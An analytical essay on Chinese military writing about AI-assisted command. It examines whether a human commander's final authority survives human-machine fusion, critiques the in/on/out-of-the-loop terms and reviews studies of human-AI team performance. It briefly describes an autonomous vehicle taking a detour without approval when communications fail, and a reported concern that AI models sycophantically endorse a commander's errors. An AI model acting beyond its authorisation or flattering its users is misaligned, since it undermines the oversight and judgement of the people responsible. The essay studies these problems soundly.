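It may also be unclear which officer should notice a problem. The South China Morning Post has reported on Chinese military articles about sea battles in which drone networks gather information and algorithms form adaptive chains of command and attack. Such a chain might connect whichever drone sees a destroyer to whichever launcher is in range. The officer at the launcher would then know little about how the software identified the ship, and the officer controlling the drone might not know that anyone was about to fire.

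Higher headquarters could decide in advance, for instance by forbidding automatic fire at any ship until further notice, so that nobody has to recognise the exception within seconds. But someone would still have to declare the crisis before the first launch and foresee what the order must cover. If the order mentioned only warships, the battery's software could still fire at a coastguard vessel. The exception for complex environments, by contrast, may be too broad. Almost any real battle is complex, so a cautious headquarters could apply the exception everywhere and delegate nothing to machines.

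## The commander's final authority

Strategic decisions are hard to tell from tactical ones, so many Chinese writers use a simpler rule. Machines may sort reports, draft plans and speed everything up, but a human commander makes the final decision and answers for it. This rule is hard to reconcile with human-machine fusion. If a commander and a program form one system and decide together, it is unclear what it means for one of them to make the final decision.

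### The New Year's Eve article

PLA Daily published a widely reported version of the rule on 31 December 2024. Indian newspapers took the formula that humans plan and AI executes from this article. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, gives neither the PLA Daily article's author nor its Chinese title. This makes it hard to judge what kind of claim the article makes, because an author's institution is a strong clue to that in this debate.

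The author gives four main reasons for keeping the final decision human. A machine cannot take responsibility for what it decides. It lacks creativity because it works within limits that its algorithms set in advance. It adapts less well than a commander, who can refine her plan as circumstances change and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. Its workings are also a "black box", so a human decision at the end guards against hidden errors.

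Creativity and adaptability are claims about how good machines are, and they would lose force if machines improved. They can't support the word "always".

A program's opacity is a good reason to want a check on it, but giving the commander the final decision is a weak one. If the program ranks the southern bridge first and cannot show why, she can compare its answer with what she knows from elsewhere, but she cannot find the flaw in its reasoning. Opacity might equally be a reason to test the program much more thoroughly before using it, or not to use it for that task.

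Responsibility would still matter if machines became better than people at everything else. But a brigade commander already answers for orders that her lieutenants give without asking her. Responsibility is therefore a reason to have a human answer for every decision, but it doesn't by itself show that a human must make each one. That conclusion requires a further premise, perhaps that a commander can fairly answer only for what she had a chance to stop.

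According to The Star, the author also claims that people usually have the last say even over advanced weapons, such as autonomous missile defence. In the same newspaper in April 2019, Yuan, Gao and Zhang had wanted machines to command missile defence because people are too slow. The two positions are compatible if one describes current practice and the other a future system, but they support different choices about what the PLA should build.

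The Star also mentions a narrower commitment. When Xi met Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that human beings, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover conventional war.

### Counting the promise

One article is weak evidence about PLA Daily, which now mentions AI in thousands of articles a year. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, has counted the articles that explicitly give a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) draws on more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. About 57,000 of them deal with AI, command or party control, and Lim searched these for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases.

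| PLA Daily articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Link AI to command | not given | not given | roughly 3 times |
| Assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

Lim concludes that the more PLA Daily covers intelligent warfare, the more often it insists that a human makes the final decision. The number of articles containing this assertion did rise, but most of the increase comes from the growth in coverage of AI. If the assertion had kept its 2018 share of all AI-related articles, it would have appeared in about 117 articles in 2025. If it had tripled along with articles on AI and command, which is the closer comparison, it would have appeared in 135. The actual number was 153, but the tripling is approximate, so rounding could explain much of the gap between 135 and 153.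 The counts show that PLA Daily kept making the assertion as its interest in AI grew, but they don't clearly show that it became more insistent.

Lim acknowledges that nobody read and classified the articles by hand, and that the numbers measure how often certain phrases occur, not what each author meant. Because "human-in-the-loop" is one of the counted phrases, a search could pick up the February 2020 article that contrasted "human in the loop" with "data in the loop", although its author wanted people to do less. It could also count Yuan, Gao and Zhang, who insist on human final authority in strategy but give machines command of most tactical decisions.

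Lim's description of the message as remarkably consistent is probably slightly overstated. Li Minghai's forecast that AI might make strategic decisions on its own appeared in PLA Daily in January 2019, within the period Lim searched. The pattern still holds across thousands of articles, but a few dissenting ones show that the editors have printed other views.

### What Beijing said about American AI in 2026

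American military operations in 2026 gave Chinese officials an occasion to state their position to foreigners. On 11 March a journalist asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and that US forces had relied heavily on AI tools against Venezuela and Iran. In the ministry's bilingual text, Jiang warns against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" or giving algorithms power over life and death. He adds that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could come true.

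Jiang's Chinese phrase for the proper arrangement is 由人主导, meaning that people should lead. The English version adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, so foreign readers received a firmer promise than Chinese readers did.

Neither version guarantees that a human will make every final decision. Jiang's complaint about AI that *excessively* affects war decisions is stricter than the usual rule in one respect, because it concerns how much the machine influences a decision and not only who approves it. Influencing the commander is the purpose of an integrated decision system, but Jiang did not indicate how much influence would be excessive.

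Six weeks later, on 23 April, a PLA Daily commentator drew a very different lesson from the war in Iran. According to Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the commentator called the American-Israeli campaign the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results. The commentator took this as practical proof of AI's value and urged the PLA to adopt it faster, calling for command software that generates several combat plans, compares them numerically and responds to sudden threats within seconds.

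The same commentary endorses the principle of "human-in-the-loop" for teams of crewed and uncrewed platforms. Just before this in Liu's quotation, the commentator expects unmanned systems to form up, break through defences and swarm autonomously. The principle as quoted does not specify whether a human approves the mission, each strike or only the launch of the swarm.

*PLA Watch #18*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, had already called Beijing's criticism hypocritical because the PLA is pursuing the same capabilities (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026). The charge is only partly fair. Jiang objected to unrestricted use, and a military can adopt AI and restrict it without contradiction. But he named no restriction that an outsider could check, which makes his position easy to hold.

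Morris and colleagues also report that some PLA writers warn of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and so undermine command authority. On this view, a commander can still make the final decision but lose authority because her officers no longer trust the orders that she and the software produce.

### Officers whom the leadership may not trust

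In *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that China's political and military leaders want to use AI in command because they do not trust the PLA's chain of command. They add that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

The essay presents the distrust as a fact and the substitution only as a possibility. The procurement requests it draws on are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy, but much weaker evidence of why.

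Leaders who doubt an officer's competence need different software from leaders who doubt her loyalty. A program that reminds an inexperienced commander to look for the enemy's reserves helps her decide. Leaders who fear that she will disobey would want a system that monitors or bypasses her, since better information wouldn't make her obey. Nouwens suggested that leaders might use AI-enabled command against disloyalty, while Bresnick and colleagues write mostly about experience.

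The purges of 2026 make both kinds of distrust more plausible. On 24 January the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August, five of the six members Xi had appointed to the Commission in 2022 were gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had made his career in discipline inspection and never commanded troops in the field. Lim also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

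These removals raise the value of anything that might replace the lost experience, but they cannot explain the PLA's interest in AI, which is at least ten years old.

Lim responds to the compensation claim by noting that articles in PLA Daily give almost no support to the idea that AI should stand in for commanders. Lim infers that leaders who used AI that way would be imposing it on an institution that has publicly opposed the idea. This is one reason Lim doubts such a policy would work, alongside a separate argument about dishonest reporting. In their earlier survey, Pollpeter and Kerrigan similarly found no article that offered AI as a cure for the "five incapables".

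This is a weaker answer to Bresnick and colleagues than it looks. Their claim is about what leaders privately want, and editors at the Commission's own newspaper would be unlikely to print that the Commission distrusts its officers. Lim accepts a version of this point, treating silence in PLA Daily as evidence of what the institution allows itself to say.

The two accounts can both be true. A newly promoted commander might receive a single recommended plan and approve it because she lacks the experience to question it. She would still have the final authority that PLA Daily promises, but the software would have replaced her judgement, which is what Bresnick and colleagues fear.

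A leader who replaces a general's judgement with AI because he distrusts his officers still has to trust the engineers who build the system and choose its data and goals. He may be less able to judge their work than the general's. In mid-March the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed three members with defence backgrounds from its official roster, including a specialist in radar and electronic information systems. Morris and colleagues see this as part of a widening scrutiny of the people who design China's weapons.

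### Which human is in command

PLA commanders usually share authority over major decisions. A brigade has a political commissar alongside its commander, and major decisions go to a party committee on which both sit. In an emergency, the commander can act first and report to the committee afterwards. The brigade answers to higher headquarters and ultimately to Xi, under the Chairman Responsibility System. Lim thinks Xi may tolerate an almost empty Central Military Commission because this system already channels operational authority through him and his personal staff.

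The commander's authority is therefore final over the machine but still subject to the Party. Suppose the brigade commander at the river rejects the program's plan, and a higher headquarters that sees the same recommendation on its own screen orders her to follow it. Someone who cannot see the river has then made the final decision, which still satisfies the rule that a human must decide last.

This allows a version of the compensation claim that PLA Daily's rule does not address. Leaders who distrust intermediate officers could use AI to assess the battlefield themselves and send orders directly to units, as some already do through skip-echelon command. A person would still make every final decision. The rule only protects human authority from machines, so it would not stop superiors from taking over a particular officer's decisions.

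By Lim's count, PLA Daily defends human command in terms of commanders and battlefields well over twenty times as often as in terms of party control. Lim cautions against reading too much into this ratio, because professional responsibility and party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who writes that only a commander can bear the responsibility of war may be defending her profession against political interference as well as against algorithms, though she could hardly say so openly.

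Technology could also make it harder for the Party to keep its own role. Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Dossier*, describe the PLA as struggling to balance political control with technological progress. A party committee cannot meet in the seconds that an AI-assisted decision cycle allows. It would have to set limits beforehand, as a headquarters does when it forbids automatic fire, and its members would then no longer make the final decision either.

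### If the pair decides, what does "last" mean?

The conflict between fusion and final authority is easiest to see when both ideas are taken literally.

1. If commander and program form one system, everything that bears on the decision has gone into their joint answer, including her knowledge and preferences.
2. Final authority means that she can then accept or reject this answer.
3. To reject it for a reason, she needs something that the joint answer left out or weighed wrongly.
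4. If she has such a reason, the two were not completely fused. If she never has one, she accepts every time, and her authority changes nothing.

The program has learned how many hours the commander would give up to save lives, so it ranks the southern bridge first, although that crossing takes seven hours. She approves. If asked why, she would probably say that fewer people would die on the southern crossing, which the program had already calculated for her. Her approval makes the plan an order, but the choice would have been the same if the program had issued the order itself.

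Now suppose the neighbouring brigade's commander has just told her by radio that his troops cannot hold out for seven hours. She overrules the program and takes the northern bridge. Her final authority matters a great deal here because she had information that the joint system lacked.

A defender of fusion could object that step 3 treats her preferences as settled before she sees the answer. People often find out what they want when they have a definite plan in front of them. She might see that the southern route crosses the village she forgot to mention, and change her goals. This last-minute contribution is real, but it depends on the program's model of her being incomplete, and engineers working on integrated systems are trying to complete it.

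The commander's final authority is compatible with human-machine fusion as long as the fusion is partial. But as the machine's model of the commander improves, she has fewer good reasons to overrule it.

The commander can also make the final choice without doing most of the narrowing. Suppose there are 256 possible plans, so that getting to one takes eight halvings. If the program cuts the list to four, it has done six of them, and the commander does the other two by picking a plan. Some of the program's six may count as hers if it discarded plans for breaking limits she set. But if she set no limits and the best plan was among the 252 discarded, she cannot choose it unless she has the program search again.

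A PLA Daily article warns of the opposite failure, in which the machine contributes too little. According to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the concern is that models will endorse a user's errors and confirm choices she has already made. A commander advised by such a model still makes the final decision, but the model has not tested her initial judgment.

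### The best answer a PLA author could give

A PLA author who wants to keep both hybrid intelligence and the commander's final authority could separate forming a decision from ordering it. The commander and the machine form the decision together, but only the commander can turn it into an order, and no unit moves until she does. On this account, it does not matter for command whether the choice of the southern bridge came from her or from the machine.

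Armies have long worked this way with human staffs. A general can approve a plan that her staff conceived, drafted and corrected, and still hold sole command. Peng, Liu and Zhang's description of the staff as the commander's "external brain" fits this view. So does the pair of articles that Xu and Yang helped to write in January 2020, one on how the command brain fuses with the commander's and the other on what does not change in intelligentized warfare. On this view, the commander with final authority is the person who can stop the plan or send it back with new goals, and who will answer for it.

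This position is coherent and probably the best one available. But because it treats the commander and machine as one system for thinking and separates them only for command, "the commander decides" describes who has authority, not whose judgement prevailed. The New Year's Eve author wanted more than that, since creativity and adaptability are reasons to use the commander's judgement, and a decision doesn't gain either quality just because she signs it.

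The comparison with a staff is also imperfect. A colonel can tell his general that her plan is a mistake, and she knows from years of working with him when to worry about his advice. He risks his career and perhaps his life on the result. A program trained on the general's past choices lacks that independence, and she may have used it in only a few exercises.

The commander's authority also depends on how much time she has. At the river, she can hold the order back for ten minutes while she thinks. At the air-defence battery, she has three seconds to launch, so the only order she can really give is the earlier one to switch on the automatic mode. The PLA author can still call this the last *human* decision, but the machine makes the final one, and the promise in PLA Daily starts to look very much like the delegation that Yuan, Gao and Zhang proposed.

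The right to reject a plan is also of little use to an officer who is afraid to use it. If a commander who has watched her superiors disappear follows the program and loses the bridge, she can blame a system that headquarters supplied. But if she overrules the program and loses it, she will be on record as having ignored a recommendation that was better, or that nobody can prove was worse. She might still overrule the program, but a leadership that wants commanders to exercise final authority would have to protect those who do so and turn out to be wrong.

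## Do in, on and out of the loop still apply?

A commander who can withhold an order is in the loop, even if a program has determined everything about the order except her approval. The phrase comes from work on simpler machines. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks this division worked for many years but that the Pentagon should now abandon it. His examples are American and mostly concern weapons. An integrated decision system gives another reason to doubt the division, because the commander and the machine influence each other long before anyone approves an order.

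### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the argument against the loop terms runs as follows.

1. The terms assume two separate deciders, a machine that acts and a person who can approve or stop it.
2. They also assume an identifiable moment at which the person approves the action or lets it go ahead.
3. In an integrated decision system, the machine shapes what the commander sees and which options she has, and her earlier choices shape the machine.
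4. Together they have therefore settled much of the outcome before the moment of approval.
5. So the place of approval no longer shows who determined the outcome.

It can still be true that an officer was in the loop, but this does not mean that the decision was mostly hers.

American writers reached much the same view in 2026 without any theory of a command brain. Annett and Giordano, both at the US National Defense University, argue in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that AI partly determines a decision by ranking, filtering and framing the information a person receives. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they add that final approval of a strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets.

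The loop terms assume two deciders, but they concern only permission to act, not how the two think. An engineer can test whether an officer is in the loop by having her withhold approval and checking whether the missile still launches. This test works however closely she and the program have reasoned together, so the terms still have meaning when human and machine thinking are fused.

The terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" support only limited conclusions because, as DiNapoli points out, they set no standard for the quality of the human's involvement. An operator who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as one who studies the target. DiNapoli draws on an article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles that a human in a loop may have. The human may be there to correct errors, slow the process down, take the blame, or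 only to preserve a job.

PLA authors still use the loop terms. Lim finds that PLA Daily discusses autonomy as a progression from in the loop to on the loop to out of the loop, in which commanders delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene. Keeping that authority is odd in the last stage, because nobody can stop a machine's individual actions when humans are out of the loop. Perhaps the newspaper means that a commander can withdraw the machine's authority afterwards. Lim's keyword searches cannot show whether the same people use the loop terms and write about fusion.

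Some Chinese military writers may not believe in a single decider. On 3 December 2026, PLA Daily credited algorithms with fast calculation, pattern recognition and processing huge amounts of information. It credited humans with understanding complex situations, judging values and bearing ultimate responsibility. The loop terms fit this division between two parties fairly well. Other articles describe the machine both as a separate party and as an extension of the human. An April 2023 PLA Daily article on crewed and uncrewed craft calls the uncrewed one a "partner" and an extended "arm" in the same sentence. The loop terms are harder to apply to an arm, which cannot ask for permission as a partner can.

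### Functions, logs and staffs

Supporters of the loop terms can also apply them to one function at a time. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn against treating a whole system as autonomous because some of its functions are. A list of functions for the brigade's river crossing might look like this:

| Function | Commander's position |
|---|---|
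| Sorting reports from scouts and drones | Out of the loop |
| Estimating her tolerance for casualties from past exercises | Out of the loop |
| Discarding all but three plans | Out of the loop |
| Choosing one of the three plans | In the loop |
| Sending the movement orders | In the loop |
| Redirecting fuel trucks during the crossing | On the loop |

The list shows how much happens before anyone consults the commander. But the entry on casualties is misleading. She is out of the loop for the casualty estimate because she can neither approve nor stop it, yet the program builds it entirely from her past choices, so she may influence this function more than any other.

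Someone also has to decide where one function ends and the next begins. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver of the same car is in the loop if the process includes switching the system on and steering, but on the loop if it includes only managing speed and distance while the driver watches. Two engineers could likewise describe the same headquarters honestly and produce different lists of its functions.

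Software can log the moment of approval. In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano propose auditable decision logs as one safeguard. A log with a name and a time proves that the commander approved the southern bridge at 14:03, and a fuller log could do more.

If the log also records which plans the software discarded, how it ranked the rest and what weight it gave to casualties, investigators could rerun the ranking with the engineers' standard weight instead of the one the software learned from the commander. They would see the northern bridge rank first and could conclude that her past choices had decided the original order, which a record of her approval alone would not show.

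This is easy only because the invented program has one weight that a person can read. A large neural network spreads what it has learned over a vast number of weights, so investigators would have to rerun it many times with different inputs and might still disagree about the cause. On 5 November 2026, PLA Daily argued that technology has embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the chain, rather than removing it from command. A log can help investigators find that hidden uncertainty only if its designers knew roughly where to look.

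The hardest objection to answer is that staffs without AI do all of this too. Staff officers decide which reports reach a general and which plans she sees, and after a year with her they know what she likes. If this influence means that the point at which a human approves a decision doesn't show who determined the outcome, that was already true before AI.

The objection is correct that the problem is old, but AI makes the answer matter more. If a colonel's choice of options settles the general's decision, a human still decided, whichever of the two it was, but if a program's choice of options settles it, perhaps no human did. An engineer who picked the program's training method two years ago did not choose between these bridges, so the fact that humans wrote the program does not show that a human made this decision.

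The terms in, on and out of the loop still describe what a machine is permitted to do, and a careful user can apply them to each function and back them up with logs. They have never been a good guide to whose judgement shaped a decision, and using them that way is both more tempting and riskier when the system is integrated.

### Three cases

#### Choosing a plan before time runs out

The brigade commander has two minutes to choose among three machine-made plans while enemy artillery finds its range. The PLA Daily article of May 2021 described decisions that rely on a commander's experience alone as "dull and slow". A designer would give roughly the same reason for offering her the three plans.

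A commander choosing among three plans ranked by software is in the loop if nothing moves until she chooses. If engineers add a timer that sends out the top-ranked plan when she has not answered within two minutes, she is on the loop, even though her screen looks the same and she may well make the same choice. This difference matters because a commander dealing with a hit on her own headquarters may not answer in time. The loop terms capture it, but they don't cover whether the software left out a better fourth plan.

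Commentators start to disagree about the label when the operator has much less time. C-RAM is an American gun system that detects and shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. In one mode, an operator certifies the target but has only a short time to do so. DiNapoli reports that some people consider such an operator out of the loop, because there is no real chance to exercise judgement.

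That seems the wrong fix. If the gun will not fire without the operator, then an operator who freezes leaves the base undefended, and calling the operator "out of the loop" hides this danger. It would be clearer to say the operator is in the loop but has no time to judge.

#### Approving an intent in advance

Commanders can also approve a purpose and some limits and leave the rest to the machine. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded, unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the safest is steep and slow, and the third runs partly under trees. The commander picks the third and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must report back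 with a recommendation.

The track turns out to be dustier than expected, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. It notifies the commander, who agrees. Slowing down adds 2–3% to the journey time. On a forty-minute trip, that would be about one minute, against a limit of two.

People disagree about whether the commander is in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker argues in *The Centaur's Dilemma* that a human is always in the loop in some way, because a human writes the first code and chooses to deploy the machine. DiNapoli cites both. If Baker is right, a military could deploy any machine and still keep a promise to have humans in the loop.

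Classifying each action separately gives a better answer. The commander was in the loop for the choice of route, on the loop for the slower speed, which she could have countermanded, and out of the loop for every turn of the wheels. These labels are accurate but understate her influence, because her preference for concealment affected all the later actions, including those she never heard about.

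The PLA Daily article of April 2023 described a similar arrangement for uncrewed craft. On 18 October 2026, PLA Daily called for "flexible command" with "dynamic authorisation", while insisting on centralised, unified command. "Dynamic authorisation" can cover human subordinates as well as machines. For machines, it would mean that headquarters widens or narrows their authority during an operation, so a label such as "in the loop" might not stay accurate throughout.

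#### A learned model acting when communications fail

Further along the track, a fallen tree blocks the vehicle. The only workable detour would add 7%, or nearly three minutes, to a forty-minute trip. The vehicle requests the commander's approval, but the message does not get through. It decides that waiting would defeat the purpose of the mission and takes the detour. The report reaches the commander while the vehicle is still on the detour, and the commander approves.

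Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, comparable to a good human subordinate using initiative. But the commander's approval cannot authorise the part of the detour that the vehicle had already driven, so she was out of the loop for that part. She was on the loop for the rest, because she could order the vehicle to turn back once the message arrived. The story is also a favourable case for the machine, since the detour works and nobody gets hurt.

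Integrated decision systems are harder to classify. Suppose the brigade commander loses contact with her headquarters during the crossing, and a program that has learned her preferences moves the reserve battalion as it predicts she would. Suppose also that the program predicted her choice correctly in 92 of 100 cases in exercises. A strong believer in fusion could say that she is still deciding, through the program.

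A model that is 92% accurate overall may be much less accurate when communications fail. Suppose it got 87 of 90 routine cases right but only five of ten unusual ones. Communications tend to fail when something unusual is happening, such as jamming or an attack on the headquarters, so the relevant accuracy would be closer to 50% than to 92%.

Even a perfect prediction of what a commander would decide does not give permission to act on it. A clerk who can guess which letters his manager would sign still may not sign them for her unless she has said so. The old terms are most useful in the case that looks most like a merger of two minds. Even if the commander later says that she would have done the same, "out of the loop" is the right description of the reserve's movement, because nobody could have stopped it.

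### How much did the human change?

If the loop terms do not measure human influence, one could count how often the human intervenes. Suppose an officer in the loop must approve 60 recommendations in 30 minutes, which gives her 30 seconds for each, and she changes three of them (5%). In another headquarters, a supervisor on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and stops nine of its 60 actions (15%). By this measure, the supervisor has more influence than the officer, even though "on the loop" implies weaker human control.

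This is quite possible, because the supervisor can choose where to spend his time, while the officer has to attend to every recommendation, including the obvious ones. If the supervisor glances at each of the 60 actions for five seconds, that takes five minutes and leaves 25 minutes for the 15 that look doubtful, or 100 seconds each. This works only if the actions unfold slowly enough for him to stop them.

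Human review may take even less than thirty seconds. In *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), Peter Layton of the British defence institute RUSI discusses Lavender, a program that Israel used in Gaza to identify people it believed to be associated with Hamas. Humans formally approved every target, but reportedly often took only about 20 seconds. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* uses the war in Ukraine to describe the general danger that there can be more targets than any operator can review, which leaves a human in the loop in name only.

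Counting changes is still an incomplete measure, because a good machine needs few of them. The two headquarters might look like this.

| | Officer in the loop | Supervisor on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations or actions | 60 | 60 |
| Changed or stopped | 3 | 9 |
| Machine's mistakes | 3 | 20 |
| Mistakes the human caught | 3 | 6 |
| Good actions the human stopped | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong results at the end | 0 | 17 |

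The officer changed less because her program made fewer mistakes, and she caught them all. The supervisor had three times her effect but ended up with 17 wrong results, because he missed 14 mistakes and stopped three good actions. If the officer's program had also made 20 mistakes, her three changes would have left at least 17 uncorrected. The 5% alone is not enough to distinguish these two situations.

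The count also leaves out what the officer did before the half-hour began. Suppose engineers replay the same 60 cases in a simulation, replacing her priorities with the factory settings, and 24 of the recommendations change. Her priorities then affected 40% of the recommendations, while her work at the screen affected 5%. The two figures can't be added, because some cases may be included in both. If the system had a perfect model of her preferences, she would change nothing at the screen, even though her past choices had shaped every recommendation.

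Replaying cases in this way is probably the best measure available for an integrated system. Real battles cannot be rerun, but wargames can. Even in a wargame, the enemy would respond to the changed decisions, so the later cases would no longer be the same. A large effect is also not necessarily a good one, because foolish priorities change recommendations too.

Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, gives another reason not to reward frequent intervention. He argues that last-minute overrides are the least reliable safeguard in combat because the human is under stress and usually knows no more than the system. His example is a white van that may carry explosives or civilians. Any rule for attacking such vans trades missed threats against wrongful attacks, and he wants institutions to settle that trade-off in advance. Operators would watch for signs that the whole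 system was going wrong. A good operator might change nothing for a month and then switch the system off, which counts as one intervention but affects everything that follows.

### What could replace the terms

DiNapoli would replace the loop terms with meaningful human control of "hybrid" human-machine systems. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can exercise it as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another.

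The proposal has the advantage of including people who never sit at the console. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy's first report blamed the crew, but safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Investigators who asked only whether the sailors were in, on or out of the loop would have missed the role of the design.

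But "understand and shape" is nearly as hard to apply as the phrase it replaces. DiNapoli doesn't specify how much shaping is enough or how to weigh the three roles against each other, so nobody can say how many hours of testing would make up for removing the operator. He considers this flexibility a strength and compares his standard to the reasonable person in negligence law. But courts have had a long time to work out what the reasonable person standard requires, and they rarely get to examine secret command software. He also admits that his operator and supervisor roughly correspond to a human in and on the loop, so he has renamed two of the old categories rather than replaced them.

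The definition is also limited to whether humans shape what the system does. In an integrated system, the machine shapes what the human wants and notices too. A commander could satisfy DiNapoli's test with preferences that a program's earlier advice had helped to form.

Hepworth and colleagues prefer "meaningful human command". They think control is the wrong aim for autonomous machines, because constant supervision cancels the benefit of autonomy and fails when an enemy jams the link. Their model is mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to subordinates. This works well for the vehicle and the dust, but less well when the machine overrides its limits to achieve its purpose, as with the fallen tree.

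Mission command also rests on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot trust anybody. As a substitute, they offer one-way "functional confidence", which a commander could gain from testing and training. The PLA could adopt the software more easily than the habits of delegation that Hepworth and colleagues build on. Western armies at least claim to have those habits, whereas Kania described a Chinese force that is reluctant to trust junior officers with decisions.

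Annett and Giordano call their alternative Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. It includes transparent outputs, auditable logs and compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates. They also grade systems on five levels, from assistive AI to highly autonomous systems, and list the human's role separately from the machine's function. Most of the Chinese prototypes fit the description of the second level, where a human still has primary authority but the machine's ranking of options has begun to shape their perception.

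The checkpoints are hard to reconcile with their own argument that human approval only at the end comes too late. Their solution is to build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, so that human choices limit every automated step. This would help with goals she can state, but not with a village she forgot to mention or a tolerance for casualties that the program inferred and she never expressed. Santoro's proposal has a similar gap. He wants people to settle trade-offs deliberately in advance, but a program that learns its weights from one commander's habits contains a trade-off that no institution discussed.

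Other proposals are narrower. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls human approval of every lethal engagement "effectively dead" because of the war in Ukraine. It proposes that commanders exercise their responsibility by selecting a program and marking areas on a map. This approach suits drones better than a headquarters choosing between plans. Layton suggests that designers decide how much weight a human-machine team gives each member. That comes closer to the main question, but RUSI's article offers no way to measure the weight once the team is working.

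*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* divides decisions into human-led, machine-led and collaborative ones. These categories could partly replace the loop terms, but they describe who leads the problem-solving, while the loop terms describe who can permit or stop the action. The two can vary independently.

| Who led the thinking | Position for the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | In the loop | A commander devises a crossing and orders it herself |
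| Machine | In the loop | She approves the top-ranked plan without changing it |
| Human | Out of the loop | Officers spend months writing firing rules, and the battery then launches by itself |
| Machine | Out of the loop | A program learns its own firing rules and launches by itself |

Authors would have to keep to the usual definitions of the loop terms, not the review's. Establishing who had led would also require logs or replayed cases. But the pairing would make some common claims easier to check. For example, a PLA author's promise that a human will stay in the loop fits both of the first two rows, but only the first describes a commander whose judgement produced the plan.

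The terms in, on and out of the loop describe what happens if the human does nothing, which is worth knowing about any weapon or headquarters. None of the replacements describes this as briefly, and "meaningful control" does not convey it. It makes sense to keep the loop terms for individual actions and to state separately who set the goals, who narrowed the options and how long the human had to consider them.

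## Whether the human still adds judgement

A commander with plenty of time, good options and the power to stop an order can still make the decision worse. Hybrid intelligence is supposed to let the commander and the machine do better together than either would alone. To test this, researchers need to score the human, the machine and the pair on the same problems.

The Chinese trials described so far do not show whether a person working with a machine does better than the machine alone. The test of the augmented-reality sand table for carrier operations showed only that it helped the people who used it. Accounts of the NUDT agent for battalion commanders do not compare officers using the agent with the agent alone.

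### What the pooled experiments found

Civilian researchers have run many experiments with all three scores. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It put the results on a common scale with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores).

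Human-AI pairs did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve with equal spread, a randomly chosen pair would beat a randomly chosen person about 67% of the time, but the better of human and AI only about 44% of the time.

The first comparison matters when a human has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons, in which case AI helps her decide better. PLA authors who present joint decision-making as a superior form of command need the second comparison to support their claim, but on average these experiments contradict it.

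The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an experiment in which the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same across different tasks.

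| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If human and AI errors were independent, people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly on hotel reviews, but needed to settle 69% correctly to match the AI's score. On birds, they settled about 86% correctly and needed 61% to match their own unaided score.

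This is a problem for the theory of the command brain, because more military tasks will come to resemble the hotel-review task as software improves. The problem also applies to inexperienced officers, who have the most to gain from a good program but are the least likely to know when to overrule it.

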